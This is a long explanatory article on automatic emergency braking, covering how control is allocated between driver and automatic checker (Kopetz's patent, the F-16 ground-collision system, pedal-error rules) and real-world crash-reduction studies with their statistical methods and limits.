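Kopetz's patent on the rule, *Method for Allocating Control in a System of Systems* (2016), gives the example of a driver overtaking a lorry on a two-lane road. Just before the car can pull back in, an oncoming vehicle appears. The driver wants to accelerate and finish the manoeuvre, but the automatic braking system detects the oncoming vehicle and brakes, which may cause the accident it is meant to prevent.

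An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how. The car is travelling at 100 km/h and the lorry at 80. The car has to gain another 10 metres on the lorry before it can pull in, and an oncoming car, also doing 100 km/h, is 150 metres away. If the driver holds the speed, the car can pull in after 1.8 seconds, when the oncoming car is still 50 metres away. If the car instead brakes at 8 m/s² and drops back 20 metres, the driver can steer in behind the lorry after about 3 seconds, when the oncoming car is 18 metres away.

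Both plans work, but switching from one to the other partway doesn't. If the checker brakes for one second and the driver then overrides it, the car is already slower than the lorry. Even if the car accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs more than four seconds to get far enough ahead of the lorry, and the oncoming car will arrive in about two seconds.

Kopetz therefore allows only one controller at a time and chooses between them by comparing two numbers, which the system recalculates about a hundred times a second. The first, the criticality index, depends on the time *T* left until the last moment when emergency braking could still stop the car. If *B* is the time the car takes to brake to a stop, then:

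- criticality = 0, if *T* is more than 4*B*;
- criticality = 1, if *T* is less than *B*;
- criticality = 1 − (*T* − *B*)/(3*B*), in between.

The second number, the engagement index, also runs from 0 to 1. It combines two scores, one from a camera that tracks where the driver is looking and one from the driver's recent use of the steering wheel and pedals. In Kopetz's sample table for combining them, a driver with a perfect score for looking has an engagement of 0.8 if the score for the controls is 0.8, and 0 if the driver does nothing with the controls.

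Under the basic rule, the driver has control when engagement is greater than criticality. With this rule alone, the overtaking driver, whose engagement is 0.8, would lose control halfway through the manoeuvre because the oncoming car is so close that criticality is 1. A second condition prevents this by letting a driver who already has control keep it while engagement stays above a fixed threshold, for which Kopetz suggests 0.7. The checker can take over only when engagement is at or below the threshold and criticality exceeds engagement. The overtaking driver therefore keeps control and completes the pass. The threshold stops control from switching back and forth during a manoeuvre.

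The rule is harder to apply to a checker that can only brake. The driver in the running example is looking at a phone and so scores 0 for looking. If the score for the controls is, say, 0.4, the sample table gives an engagement of 0.2. Kopetz assumes a braking time of 1.6 seconds at 50 km/h, so criticality passes 0.2 about 5.4 seconds before the last moment to brake. Production AEB acts far later, and full braking that early would be absurd. But Kopetz was writing about cars with an autonomous control system, which could use those seconds to slow down gently. The patent gives no test results, and its table and threshold are only examples.

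### The F-16's ground-collision system

The US Air Force faced the same choice with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on its F-16 fighters. The system predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. Fighter pilots often fly low and dive towards the ground on purpose, so a checker that acted too early would make the aircraft useless for some of its missions.

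Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016, less than two years after Auto GCAS entered service. A student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice called out "altitude", then "pull up", and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered the student three times to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

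The developers ranked their requirements in an order that looks odd for a collision-avoidance system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere.
3. Prevent collisions.

The first heading includes the pilot's right to interrupt a recovery or start one by hand. The system also must not act during aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is too slow, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Without that last rule, a faulty navigation unit could lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Under the second heading, the system must stay inactive during landings, and the pilot can turn it off. The pilot can also switch from the normal mode to a "min" mode, which permits very low flying but has smaller safety margins and gives less protection. Hobbs and colleagues say that this order of priorities was critical to the system's acceptance.

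To stay out of the pilot's way, the developers needed to know when an alert pilot would already have pulled up. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g-loads, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the manoeuvre was. The developers measured the timing as "time available", which is zero when a recovery would just scrape the ground. From the results, they decided that an automatic recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available, because an alert pilot would have acted by then. In the 2016 dive, the aircraft was losing at least 900 feet a second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to about 1,350 feet.

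The F-16's developers could measure a point after which hardly any pilot would still be diving on purpose. This leaves a period in which the system can act without interfering and still prevent the crash. AEB on a motorway often has no such period, because a driver can still swerve after it is too late to brake, and some drivers do intend to pass that closely. At high speed, the point after which hardly any driver would still be that close on purpose may come after the car has left the safe set.

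Once the recovery begins, Auto GCAS holds it until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, and then returns control. The pilot can override the recovery at any time. Pilots also trusted the system more because they knew they could turn it off. But one pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection. This is a practical reason to rank avoiding interference above preventing collisions, since the system can't prevent collisions when it is off.

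*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also says that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98% of those. The count of saves includes only successes. Judging the balance the developers struck would also require the number of false fly-ups and the number of crashes that happened with the system switched off or interrupted.

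The F-16's checker also has a simpler perception task than a car's. According to AFRL, it relies on GPS and a digital terrain database. The terrain is fixed and already mapped, whereas AEB has to detect obstacles and predict their movements. This makes it harder for AEB to achieve a low false-alarm rate, so a driver has more reason than a pilot to want an override.

### When the driver presses the wrong pedal

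Giving the driver the final say is hardest to justify when the driver means to brake but presses the accelerator. When the car fails to slow down, that driver may well press harder. Under Regulation 152, flooring the accelerator is a standard example of a conscious action that overrides AEB. The pedal sensor registers the same movement whether the driver is overruling the checker or trying to stop, so a driver who presses the wrong pedal can cancel automatic braking by mistake.

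Kopetz's rule has the same weakness. Such a driver is probably staring at the obstacle and working the controls vigorously, which would produce a high engagement index and keep the driver in charge, even though a fully engaged driver can still be wrong.

According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, older drivers in Japan are eight times as likely as other age groups to press the wrong pedal. Japan proposed an international rule in 2022, and the resulting UN Regulation No. 175 came into force in June 2025. It covers a narrow situation in which the checker can safely override the accelerator.

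*ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* (2026), a summary from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), sets out the test. The car stands 1 or 1.5 metres from another vehicle, a wall or a pedestrian target, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it doesn't hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would without the system's intervention. A car that accelerates at 4 m/s² would reach about 10 km/h over 1 metre and 12 km/h over 1.5 metres, so it could pass with impacts at about 7 and 8 km/h. The regulation therefore requires the car to limit the effect of the driver's mistake, but doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

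The original version covered only cars starting from a standstill. In January 2026 Japan adopted a stricter version that also covers cars creeping forward, as an automatic does when the driver releases the brake. A creeping car must either avoid the obstacle or cut its acceleration by the moment of impact. The function can have an off setting, but the car must show the driver when the function is off, and the regulation sets conditions for turning it back on. Japan will apply the stricter version to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

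SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) describes systems, one of which Toyota already sells, that suppress sudden acceleration unless there are signs that the driver intends it. A driver who has just braked probably knows which pedal is which, and one who is signalling a turn or climbing a hill has an ordinary reason to press hard. These cues are more useful to the checker than a general measure of attention, because they help show whether this particular command makes sense.

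A driver stopped a metre from a wall almost never has a good reason to accelerate fully, and loses only a few seconds if the system wrongly blocks acceleration. The same mistake during overtaking could be fatal. It is therefore reasonable to give the checker more authority over a stationary car than over a fast one, but many pedal errors happen outside the situation that such a system covers. At a UN meeting in November 2025, Canada presented 14 real collisions that drivers had caused by pressing the wrong pedal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that only a few of them would have triggered a system built to Regulation 175.

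Regulators are looking for ways to close the gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for improvements to the AEBS Regulations* (2025), Germany has suggested that UN experts examine how AEB should work with pedal-error control. A separate UN group is drafting a global version of the pedal-error rule and planned research in 2026 on broadening the conditions for intervention. Broader conditions would also cause the system to override more drivers who pressed the accelerator on purpose. GlobalAutoRegs' *Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (GTR)* (2026) records that the group discussed unwarranted interventions that September, including at intersections and railway crossings. For example, a driver caught between lowered barriers at a crossing may need to accelerate toward one to get off the tracks.

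## How much automatic braking reduces crashes

Cars with automatic braking run into the vehicle in front about half as often as cars without it, even though drivers can override the system and, in many cars, switch it off. American studies have found reductions near 50% whether they measured how much the cars were on the road from insurance records, odometer readings or the crash records themselves.

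In a rear-end crash, the *striking* vehicle hits the *struck* vehicle from behind. AEB monitors the road ahead, so it should reduce how often a car strikes others without changing how often others strike it. The largest studies rely on that assumption, but an early IIHS study gave a reason to doubt it.

### Early estimates, when AEB was an optional extra

*Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crash rates for cars with and without these systems in 22 US states from 2010 to 2014. Most of the systems were optional at the time, so Cicchino, a researcher at IIHS, could compare cars of the same model. The study counted crashes per insured vehicle year, which is one car insured for a year or two cars insured for six months each.

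| System | Striking crashes | Striking crashes with injuries | Struck from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward collision warning alone | −27% | −20% | −13% |
| Low-speed AEB without a warning | −43% | −45% | −12% |
| Forward collision warning with AEB | −50% | −56% | +20% |

The low-speed system worked only up to 19 mph (31 km/h) and braked without warning the driver first. It was standard on two Volvo models, which Cicchino compared with other luxury cars and SUVs of similar size. If every vehicle in the country had had warning and braking systems as effective as those in the study, almost a million police-reported rear-end crashes might not have happened in 2014.

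Cicchino (2018), in *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, did the same for General Motors cars from model years 2013 to 2015. Cars with warning and braking struck another vehicle 236 times in about 82,000 insured vehicle years, or 2.9 times per thousand. Cars of the same models with neither system did so 5.9 times per thousand. The raw reduction was 51%, or 43% after adjusting for the driver's age, sex, marital status and insurance risk, the type of headlights, and the car's model and location. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 25% to 57%, because there were only 236 crashes. The reduction with warning alone was 17%.

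Such adjustments matter because drivers differ. In the General Motors data, cars insured for drivers aged 70 or over struck another vehicle 67% less often than cars insured for drivers under 25, a bigger difference than AEB made. Insurance records include a driver's age but not how closely that driver follows other cars. People who paid extra for AEB may have already been more careful, or they may have bought it because they knew they were less careful. Cicchino calls this an important limitation that could raise or lower the estimates.

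Cicchino cites two studies from outside the United States that found smaller effects, although they tested only low-speed systems. In Sweden, Isaksson-Hellman and Lindman (2016) found that Volvos with low-speed AEB had 27% fewer rear-end crashes than Volvos without it. Fildes and colleagues (2015) studied Volvos and Mazdas in Europe and Australia and found 38% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries.

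### The PARTS study of 98 million vehicles

The most extensive evidence now comes from PARTS. For its November 2025 study, PARTS searched the records of 21.2 million police-reported crashes from 16 states for the 98 million vehicles in its equipment data, using vehicle identification numbers. It found 7.7 million of those vehicles.

| Striking crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | Crashes with AEB | Crashes without AEB |
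|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5% to 49.7% | 115,223 | 467,498 |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8% to 56.8% | 8,375 | 37,663 |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2% to 46.9% | 1,064 | 4,680 |

If the 49.1% estimate is right, the cars with AEB would have had about 226,000 striking crashes without it, so it prevented roughly 111,000 in those states. Pedestrian AEB had a much smaller effect, reducing crashes with pedestrians and cyclists by 8.5%.

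AEB can reduce injuries by preventing a crash altogether or by slowing the car enough that nobody is hurt. PARTS can't separate these two effects, because in both cases the records show no injury crash. Together, they help explain why the reduction is larger for crashes with moderate or worse injuries than for all crashes.

The smaller reduction in fatal and serious injuries doesn't fit this pattern. PARTS suggests that these crashes often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. Physics supports the explanation about speed, since a system that brakes late at motorway speeds can only soften the impact. There were too few deaths for PARTS to estimate an effect on fatal crashes alone.

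Newer systems appear to prevent more crashes. The reduction in all striking crashes rose from 45.5% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6% for 2021 to 2023. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025), based on the same vehicles, found almost the same rise, from 46% to 52%. For fatal and serious injuries, the estimate rose from 36.1% to 44.3%, but the numbers were too small to rule out chance.

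The estimates for the newest cars need an extra assumption, because almost all of these cars have AEB and few without it are left for comparison. Newer cars also tend to crash less for other reasons. PARTS measured that general improvement among cars without AEB from model years 2015 to 2019, assumed it continued at the same pace, and subtracted it from the results for later cars. If other safety improvements sped up after 2019, part of the apparent progress in AEB is due to them. Still, a rise of about six points over six years is small compared with the improvement in AAA's track tests.

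### Working out a rate without knowing the mileage

Crash counts are hard to interpret without a measure of exposure, or how much the cars were driven. If cars with AEB have half as many crashes, AEB may be preventing crashes, or the cars may have been driven half as much. PARTS didn't know how far its 98 million vehicles had travelled, so it used quasi-induced exposure, which estimates exposure from the crash records. The method needs a *control crash*, a type of crash that AEB should not affect but that becomes more likely the more a car is driven. PARTS used crashes in which the car was struck from behind.

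Suppose that cars without AEB have *r* striking crashes per mile, and that other vehicles strike them from behind *s* times per mile. AEB reduces the first rate by a fraction *e*, to *r*(1 − *e*), and leaves the second unchanged. Cars with AEB travel *M*₁ miles in total and cars without it travel *M*₀ miles. The police records will then contain:

- for cars with AEB, *r*(1 − *e*)*M*₁ striking crashes and *sM*₁ control crashes;
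- for cars without AEB, *rM*₀ striking crashes and *sM*₀ control crashes.

Dividing striking crashes by control crashes within each group removes the mileage. The result, called the odds, is *r*(1 − *e*)/*s* with AEB and *r*/*s* without it. Dividing the odds with AEB by the odds without it then removes *r* and *s*:

odds ratio = 1 − *e*

The reduction is therefore one minus the odds ratio. PARTS's figure of 49.1% corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.509.

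A smaller PARTS dataset, for which the carmakers also supplied odometer readings, illustrates the method. Cars with AEB had 6,104 striking crashes and 25,925 control crashes, or odds of 0.235. Cars without it had 5,213 and 10,502, or odds of 0.496. The odds ratio is 0.474, a reduction of 53%. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) adjusts for model year, state, calendar year and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, which lowers the estimate to 48%. It uses logistic regression, which estimates the odds ratio while holding those factors constant. The main studies also adjust for the driver's age and sex, the weather, the speed limit and other factors.

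Like mileage, anything that raises both kinds of crash in the same proportion cancels out. If AEB owners drive more in heavy traffic, for example, they may both strike and be struck more often, and the odds ratio stays about the same. But a careful driver who keeps a long gap will strike fewer vehicles and may still be struck just as often. The control crash therefore corrects for how much people drive but not for how well they drive. If careful people were more likely to own AEB, its estimated benefit would include the effect of their care, except for whatever the adjustments for age and other factors remove.

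### Whether other drivers hit cars with AEB more often

In the final 2017 study, cars with both warning and AEB were hit from behind 20% more often, although these crashes had at first seemed a safe choice of control. IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes*, which reported an early version of the analysis, left them out because the technology wouldn't be expected to prevent them.

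AEB could make other drivers hit the car from behind more often. When it brakes hard at the last moment, the driver behind has less time to react, and when it brakes for no reason, that driver has no cue from the traffic ahead. If AEB does cause more of these crashes, the control crash is not independent of AEB and the estimate is biased.

The size of the bias is easy to calculate. If AEB multiplies the rate of control crashes by *k*, the cars with AEB have *ksM*₁ of them instead of *sM*₁. The odds ratio becomes (1 − *e*)/*k*, and so:

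*e* = 1 − *k* × odds ratio

If other drivers hit cars with AEB 20% more often, *k* is 1.2. PARTS's odds ratio of 0.509 then means that AEB still reduces striking crashes by 1 − 1.2 × 0.509, or 39%, instead of 49%. The method would have overstated the benefit because it treats the extra control crashes as a sign of extra driving. For AEB to have no effect on striking crashes, other drivers would have to hit cars with AEB almost twice as often.

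A 20% rise in control crashes would also be a harm in itself. In the odometer dataset, cars without AEB had about twice as many control crashes as striking crashes. If the 2017 results applied to those cars, a 50% fall in striking crashes would prevent about 2,600 crashes, and a 20% rise in control crashes would add about 2,100. The added crashes would offset most of the reduction, at least for a group of fairly new cars surrounded by older ones.

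The 2017 study's estimate of 50%, close to PARTS's 49%, doesn't depend on the control crash, because Cicchino counted striking crashes per insured vehicle year. That rate doesn't account for mileage, though. The cars with warning and AEB may have been struck more often because their owners drove 20% more. If so, being struck would be a good control after all, and the true reduction per mile in the 2017 data would be 58%. The crash counts alone can't show whether the additional control crashes came from harder braking or from more driving.

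PARTS collected odometer readings for 8.6 million vehicles of model years 2018 to 2023, covering two models from each of nine carmakers. The readings came from dealer visits or the cars' data connections, and PARTS used them to estimate each vehicle's mileage at the end of every year. Cars with AEB had 50% fewer striking crashes per mile than those without it. When PARTS applied quasi-induced exposure to the same vehicles, it estimated a 48% reduction.

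PARTS also used the odometer data to measure the control crash directly. Other vehicles hit the cars with AEB 6% less often per mile (confidence interval 1% to 10% less). A second version of the model, which treated each vehicle separately, gave a wider interval, from 14% less to 3% more. Even a 3% rise is far below a 20% rise. If the 6% is real, *k* is 0.94 and the reduction in the main study should be about 52%, so the usual method slightly understates the benefit.

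In the mileage study, only 44% of the crash-involved vehicles of the chosen models had usable mileage, and PARTS couldn't link miles to the driver's age or to road conditions. The study covers a few models, none built before 2018, so it can't show whether the early systems that Cicchino studied had a real problem that carmakers later fixed.

A study of pickup trucks provides another check because it used both methods on the same vehicles. Cicchino (2023), *Effects of forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking on rear-end crashes*, used crashes from 25 states between 2017 and 2020. Quasi-induced exposure gave a 34% reduction in striking crashes for pickups with AEB. The rate per registered vehicle year was 43% lower, according to IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash rates for pickups, but few are equipped*. By the formula above, the two figures are consistent if other vehicles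 hit the equipped pickups about 14% less often per registered year. According to the mileage study, the pickup research did find a reduction of this kind. The owners of the equipped pickups may have driven less, in which case the 34% is the better estimate.

The 20% rise does not appear in either of these later comparisons, and in the 2017 study, cars with only a warning or only low-speed braking were struck less often than cars with no system. The rise therefore seems specific to one group of early cars and their owners, and 49% is a better estimate than 39% for the current fleet.

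The pickup results extend the evidence to heavier vehicles, which take longer to get AEB. The reduction in crashes with injuries was 34% by one method and 42% by the other, similar to the reduction in all crashes. Cicchino adds that research has also established consistent benefits for large trucks.

### What insurance claims add

Insurance claims show a smaller benefit than police records. HLDI's *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025) analysed claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, covering more than 11 million insured vehicle years. Cars whose only front system was AEB with forward collision warning had 13% fewer claims for damage to other people's property and 9% fewer for injuries to other people, but only 3% fewer for damage to the insured car.

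Part of the gap arises because the claims data don't record the type of crash. AEB is aimed mainly at rear-end collisions, but a property damage claim may also come from a scrape in a car park or a collision at a junction. Wakeman (2025), presenting HLDI data, put front-to-rear crashes at 43% of claims for vehicle damage. If AEB prevented 49% of those and nothing else, total claims would fall by about 21%. The 13% reduction for Mazda's basic package corresponds to preventing about 30% of front-to-rear claims. The conversion is rough, but a figure below 49% is reasonable for a package that Mazda sold only on cars from 2015 to 2018, before its AEB could detect pedestrians.

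Cars with more driver assistance systems had fewer insurance claims. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports a 39% reduction in property damage claims for the largest package. This reduction can't be attributed to AEB alone, because the package also included lane systems, adaptive cruise control, automatic high beams, a drowsiness alert and automatic braking in reverse. Reversing is a common cause of small claims, and IIHS names rear braking and the improved front AEB as the additions that made the most difference.

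A difference of a few percentage points between packages is weak evidence about the systems in them. Among the intermediate packages, cars with pedestrian AEB and lane-keeping assistance had 30% fewer property damage claims, while cars that also had the drowsiness alert had only 23% fewer. An alert that sounds after 20 minutes of driving is unlikely to cause crashes, so the difference probably comes from chance or from other differences between the cars and their owners.

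AEB also raises the average cost of the remaining claims. With the basic package, the average payment rose by about 4%, partly because crashes damage expensive sensors and partly because AEB prevents many cheap, low-speed crashes. Total payments for damage to other people's property still fell by 10%, while total payments for the insured cars hardly changed. IIHS's *How crash avoidance tech simultaneously raises and slashes repair costs* describes another HLDI comparison, in which the average claim for damage to the insured car was about 10% higher with a package of driver-assistance systems.

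HLDI then divided the claims by size. Mazda's earlier packages slightly reduced small and medium claims for damage to the insured car, but the number of large claims rose. The later packages reduced claims of all three sizes. HLDI takes this as a sign that early systems did little at high speed and newer ones do more, which agrees with the track tests.

### When the car in front stops for a camera

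Red-light cameras increase rear-end crashes, which AEB should prevent. Some drivers brake suddenly at a changing light to avoid a fine, and the car behind hits them. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) describes a study that pooled 35 earlier evaluations of the cameras and found a 21% increase in rear-end crashes where they were installed. The researchers then used crash records from 19 states to estimate how much AEB reduces rear-end crashes at junctions with traffic lights, and combined the two results.

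With AEB on 28% of vehicles, roughly its share in the US since 2023, the increase in rear-end crashes at camera junctions shrinks from 21% to 19%. If every vehicle had AEB, it would shrink to 14%. Both figures are consistent with AEB preventing about a third of the additional crashes, compared with 49% of rear-end crashes in general. However, they were calculated from two separate sets of data, not from a count of crashes at camera junctions.

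The cameras reduce injury crashes by 19% to 20% whether or not the cars have automatic emergency braking, because most of that reduction comes from preventing side-on collisions between cars crossing the junction.

### How much of the effect is the warning

Every car with AEB in the PARTS data also had forward collision warning, so the 49% reduction is for the two systems combined. PARTS didn't study the warning by itself because so few newer models have it without AEB.

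In the 2017 results, warning alone prevented 27 of every 100 striking crashes, and warning and automatic braking together prevented 50. Braking's own contribution could be more or less than the difference of 23. Automatic braking might have prevented many of the 27 without the warning. It may also have depended on the warning for some of the 23, if drivers had already begun to slow down when the car took over.

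Comparing cars with and without automatic braking also fails to isolate its effect, because carmakers rarely change one feature at a time. In Cicchino's General Motors study, the reduction in crashes was 17% with warning alone and 43% with braking added. The cars with only a warning used a camera with a range of up to 60 metres, and their system worked only above 25 mph. The cars with braking used radar with a range of about 110 metres, and their system worked even at very low speeds. They also had adaptive cruise control, which may have prevented some crashes before either system was needed.

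The closest evidence on automatic braking without a warning comes from Volvo's low-speed system, which reduced striking crashes by 43%. The pickup study also suggests that most of the reduction comes from braking. In that study, warning alone had no measurable effect on the total number of striking crashes under quasi-induced exposure, though it was associated with 22% fewer striking crashes that caused injuries. Across the studies, warning alone prevented roughly 0% to 27% of striking crashes, and cars with automatic braking always had a larger reduction.

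### Installed but not necessarily switched on

The PARTS data show which systems a car had when it left the factory, but not whether AEB was switched on at the time of a crash, whether snow was covering the sensor, or whether the driver overrode the braking. Crashes in which AEB was off, blocked or overridden therefore count as crashes with AEB.

Counting cars with AEB switched off as equipped makes the system look less effective than it is when active. If AEB was off in one in ten equipped cars, and those cars crashed as often as cars without it, the measured 49.1% reduction would be nine-tenths of the true effect, which would be about 55%. The correction is probably smaller, because few drivers seem to switch AEB off. PARTS expects the problem to be greater for lane-keeping assistance, which drivers use less.

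The better figure depends on the purpose. A regulator deciding whether to require AEB needs to know its effect across all cars equipped with it, including those whose drivers turn it off. An engineer measuring how well the checker performs needs to know its effect when it is active, which equipment records can't show. PARTS has proposed collecting data on miles driven with each system switched on.

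### How the effect varies with the driver and the road

AEB prevents a smaller share of crashes for older drivers. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) quotes earlier PARTS estimates of a 52.3% reduction for drivers under 25, 49.7% for those aged 25 to 64, 42.4% for those aged 65 to 74 and 35.3% for those aged 75 and over. The cause is unknown. Older drivers may respond more slowly to the warning, or may have more of the kinds of crash that AEB handles badly. Either way, the percentage depends on both the checker and the driver, so the same sensors and brakes could prevent a different share of crashes under a primary controller that makes different mistakes.

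PARTS found that, among vehicles with AEB, lighter ones had fewer front-to-rear crashes, by about 4% for every 1,000 pounds. This may be one reason the estimated reductions are smaller for pickups than for cars.

The 2026 study also examined road conditions, using about 495,000 crashes in which one vehicle struck another. For each condition, PARTS compared the share of striking vehicles that had AEB with the share of struck vehicles that had it. If AEB worked equally well in every condition, the relation between the two shares would stay the same. It was about the same on wet roads as on dry ones. On ice and snow, and on curves, cars with AEB made up more of the striking vehicles than expected, which suggests that AEB works less well there. Only about 2% of the crashes happened on surfaces other than dry or wet road, so those surfaces have little effect on the overall figure. The records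 don't show whether the cars detected the obstacle too late or braked in time and slid.

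## Crashes that automatic braking misses

Cars with automatic braking still have about half of the rear-end crashes they would otherwise have, and most of the crashes with pedestrians. In some of these, the driver had switched the system off or overridden it. Others are missed detections, where the checker should have prevented the crash but responded too late or not at all.

A crash can get past the checker in several ways:

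- The software never recognises the object as something to brake for.
- It recognises the object, but too late to stop.
- It brakes, but the car is going too fast or the braking is too weak to lose enough speed.
- The situation lies outside what the designers built the system for, such as a crash at 60 mph in a car whose AEB works only up to 19 mph.

The last of these is a design limit and not strictly a missed detection, but crash records rarely show the difference. Testers on a track can often tell the causes apart because they know when the car warned and when it braked.

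### A dummy crossing the road at night

For AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), testers drove four cars with dipped headlights at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy that walked across an unlit track. They released the accelerator after a warning but never braked.

| Car | Avoided the dummy | Hit it after braking | Hit it without braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 | 1 | 2 |
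| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The cars avoided the dummy in 12 of the 20 runs. In 2019, older versions of the same models hit it in all 16 runs without warning or braking.

In three of the eight collisions, the car showed no sign of recognising the dummy. In another, the Accord began braking 0.53 seconds before impact. At 40 km/h, a car that brakes at 9 m/s² has to start at least 0.62 seconds before impact to stop in time, so the Accord braked too late and hit the dummy at about 18 km/h.

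Braking early doesn't always prevent a crash, as two runs with the Malibu show. In both, the car started braking when impact was about 0.8 seconds away. It avoided the dummy by more than a metre in one run but hit it at 35 km/h in the other, where its deceleration before impact averaged less than 2 m/s².

The Tesla did worse in daylight than in the dark. It warned the driver in all five daytime runs with the dummy in ordinary clothes, but never applied the emergency brakes. In three runs, the car missed the dummy by 14 to 22 centimetres, only because electric cars slow down when the driver releases the accelerator. In the other two, it hit the dummy at about 26 km/h, and would have hit it much harder if the driver had ignored the warning.

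### How many pedestrian crashes AEB prevents

Crash records show a smaller benefit in crashes with people outside cars than in rear-end collisions, but estimates of the difference vary. In its November 2025 study, PARTS found that pedestrian AEB reduced injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by 8.5% (95% confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). The reduction was 7.9% for crashes with moderate or worse injuries and 10.0% for fatal and serious ones. The interval for the last figure is wide (1.5% to 17.8%), so the data don't show that the effect depends on severity.

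Earlier, *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) found reductions of 25% to 27% in all pedestrian crashes and 29% to 30% in those that caused injuries. A Swedish study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash* (Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall, 2025), falls in between, with reductions of about 20% for both pedestrians and cyclists, give or take 10 percentage points.

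The choice of method doesn't explain the gap between the two American studies. Cicchino used quasi-induced exposure, as PARTS did, and also compared crash rates per insured vehicle year, and the two methods gave almost the same results. Several other differences between the studies could matter.

One difference is the choice of cars. Cicchino compared cars of the same model with and without pedestrian AEB, when it was an optional extra. This removes differences between models, but buyers who paid for the option may have been more careful drivers. The study also covered about 1,500 crashes, while PARTS covered about 17,000 and a much wider range of models.

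Another is that PARTS counted cyclists together with pedestrians, and some systems may detect only pedestrians. About 24% of the cars in Amin and colleagues' control crashes had AEB that could detect pedestrians, but only 14% had AEB that could detect cyclists. If many American cars also lacked cyclist detection, including cyclist crashes would lower the PARTS estimate.

The PARTS estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the control crash, because the estimated effect is small. An 8.5% reduction corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.915. In the PARTS mileage study, other vehicles hit cars with AEB 6% less often per mile. If that also holds for cars with pedestrian AEB, the true reduction is 1 − 0.94 × 0.915, or 14%. The same correction raises the rear-end estimate only from 49% to 52%.

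A reduction of 10% to 20% seems a reasonable reading of the three studies. Even the highest estimate is well below the rear-end average.

Amin and colleagues also found no sign that AEB makes the crashes it doesn't prevent milder. Among pedestrians whose injuries a hospital had recorded, 12.3% of those hit by cars with pedestrian AEB had serious injuries, compared with 11.9% of those hit by cars without it. They suggest that the system may have prevented about a fifth of the crashes and done nothing in the rest. The data are too limited to show that it did nothing in the rest, because only 138 of these pedestrians were hit by cars with the system. Also, if AEB prevents the crashes that are easier to avoid, the remaining ones will be more severe on average, which could hide a benefit from partial braking. In the AAA tests, the car had braked before five of the eight collisions.

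### Darkness, speed and turning

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports that about three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen at night. It also reports Cicchino's finding that pedestrian AEB reduced the odds of a pedestrian crash by 32% in daylight and by 33% under artificial light at dawn, dusk or night, but made no difference on unlit roads at night. The system also had no measurable effect where the speed limit was 50 mph (80 km/h) or higher, or when the car was turning.

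These comparisons come from fewer than 650 crashes, divided into smaller groups, so a modest benefit on unlit roads could have gone unnoticed. For crashes in darkness, Amin and colleagues found a 17% reduction, give or take 18 points, but that category includes both lit and unlit roads. The two studies are compatible, and neither shows that the systems in those cars worked on unlit roads.

Sensor type alone doesn't explain how well automatic braking works at night. IIHS tested eight small SUVs on a dark track. A Volkswagen that used only radar did as well in the dark as in daylight, but its daylight result was the worst of the eight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two that had only cameras. Good headlights didn't reliably improve the results.

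At high speed, uncertainty about what a pedestrian will do limits AEB even in good light. Suppose the system brakes only once a person walking at 5 km/h is within a metre of the car's path, because until then the person could still stop. The person will reach the path 0.72 seconds later. If the car would get there at the same moment without braking, instant braking at 9 m/s² can stop it in time only from 47 km/h or less. From 80 km/h, it would hit the person at about 52 km/h. To do better, the system has to brake earlier, for people who might still stop at the kerb.

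Automatic braking may have trouble with turns because the software has to predict the car's path. If it assumes that the car will stay on its present course, a pedestrian crossing a side road is outside the predicted path until the driver starts to turn. By then, there may be little time left to brake. Amin and colleagues found a 34% reduction in pedestrian crashes at intersections, but that figure includes cars driving straight across.

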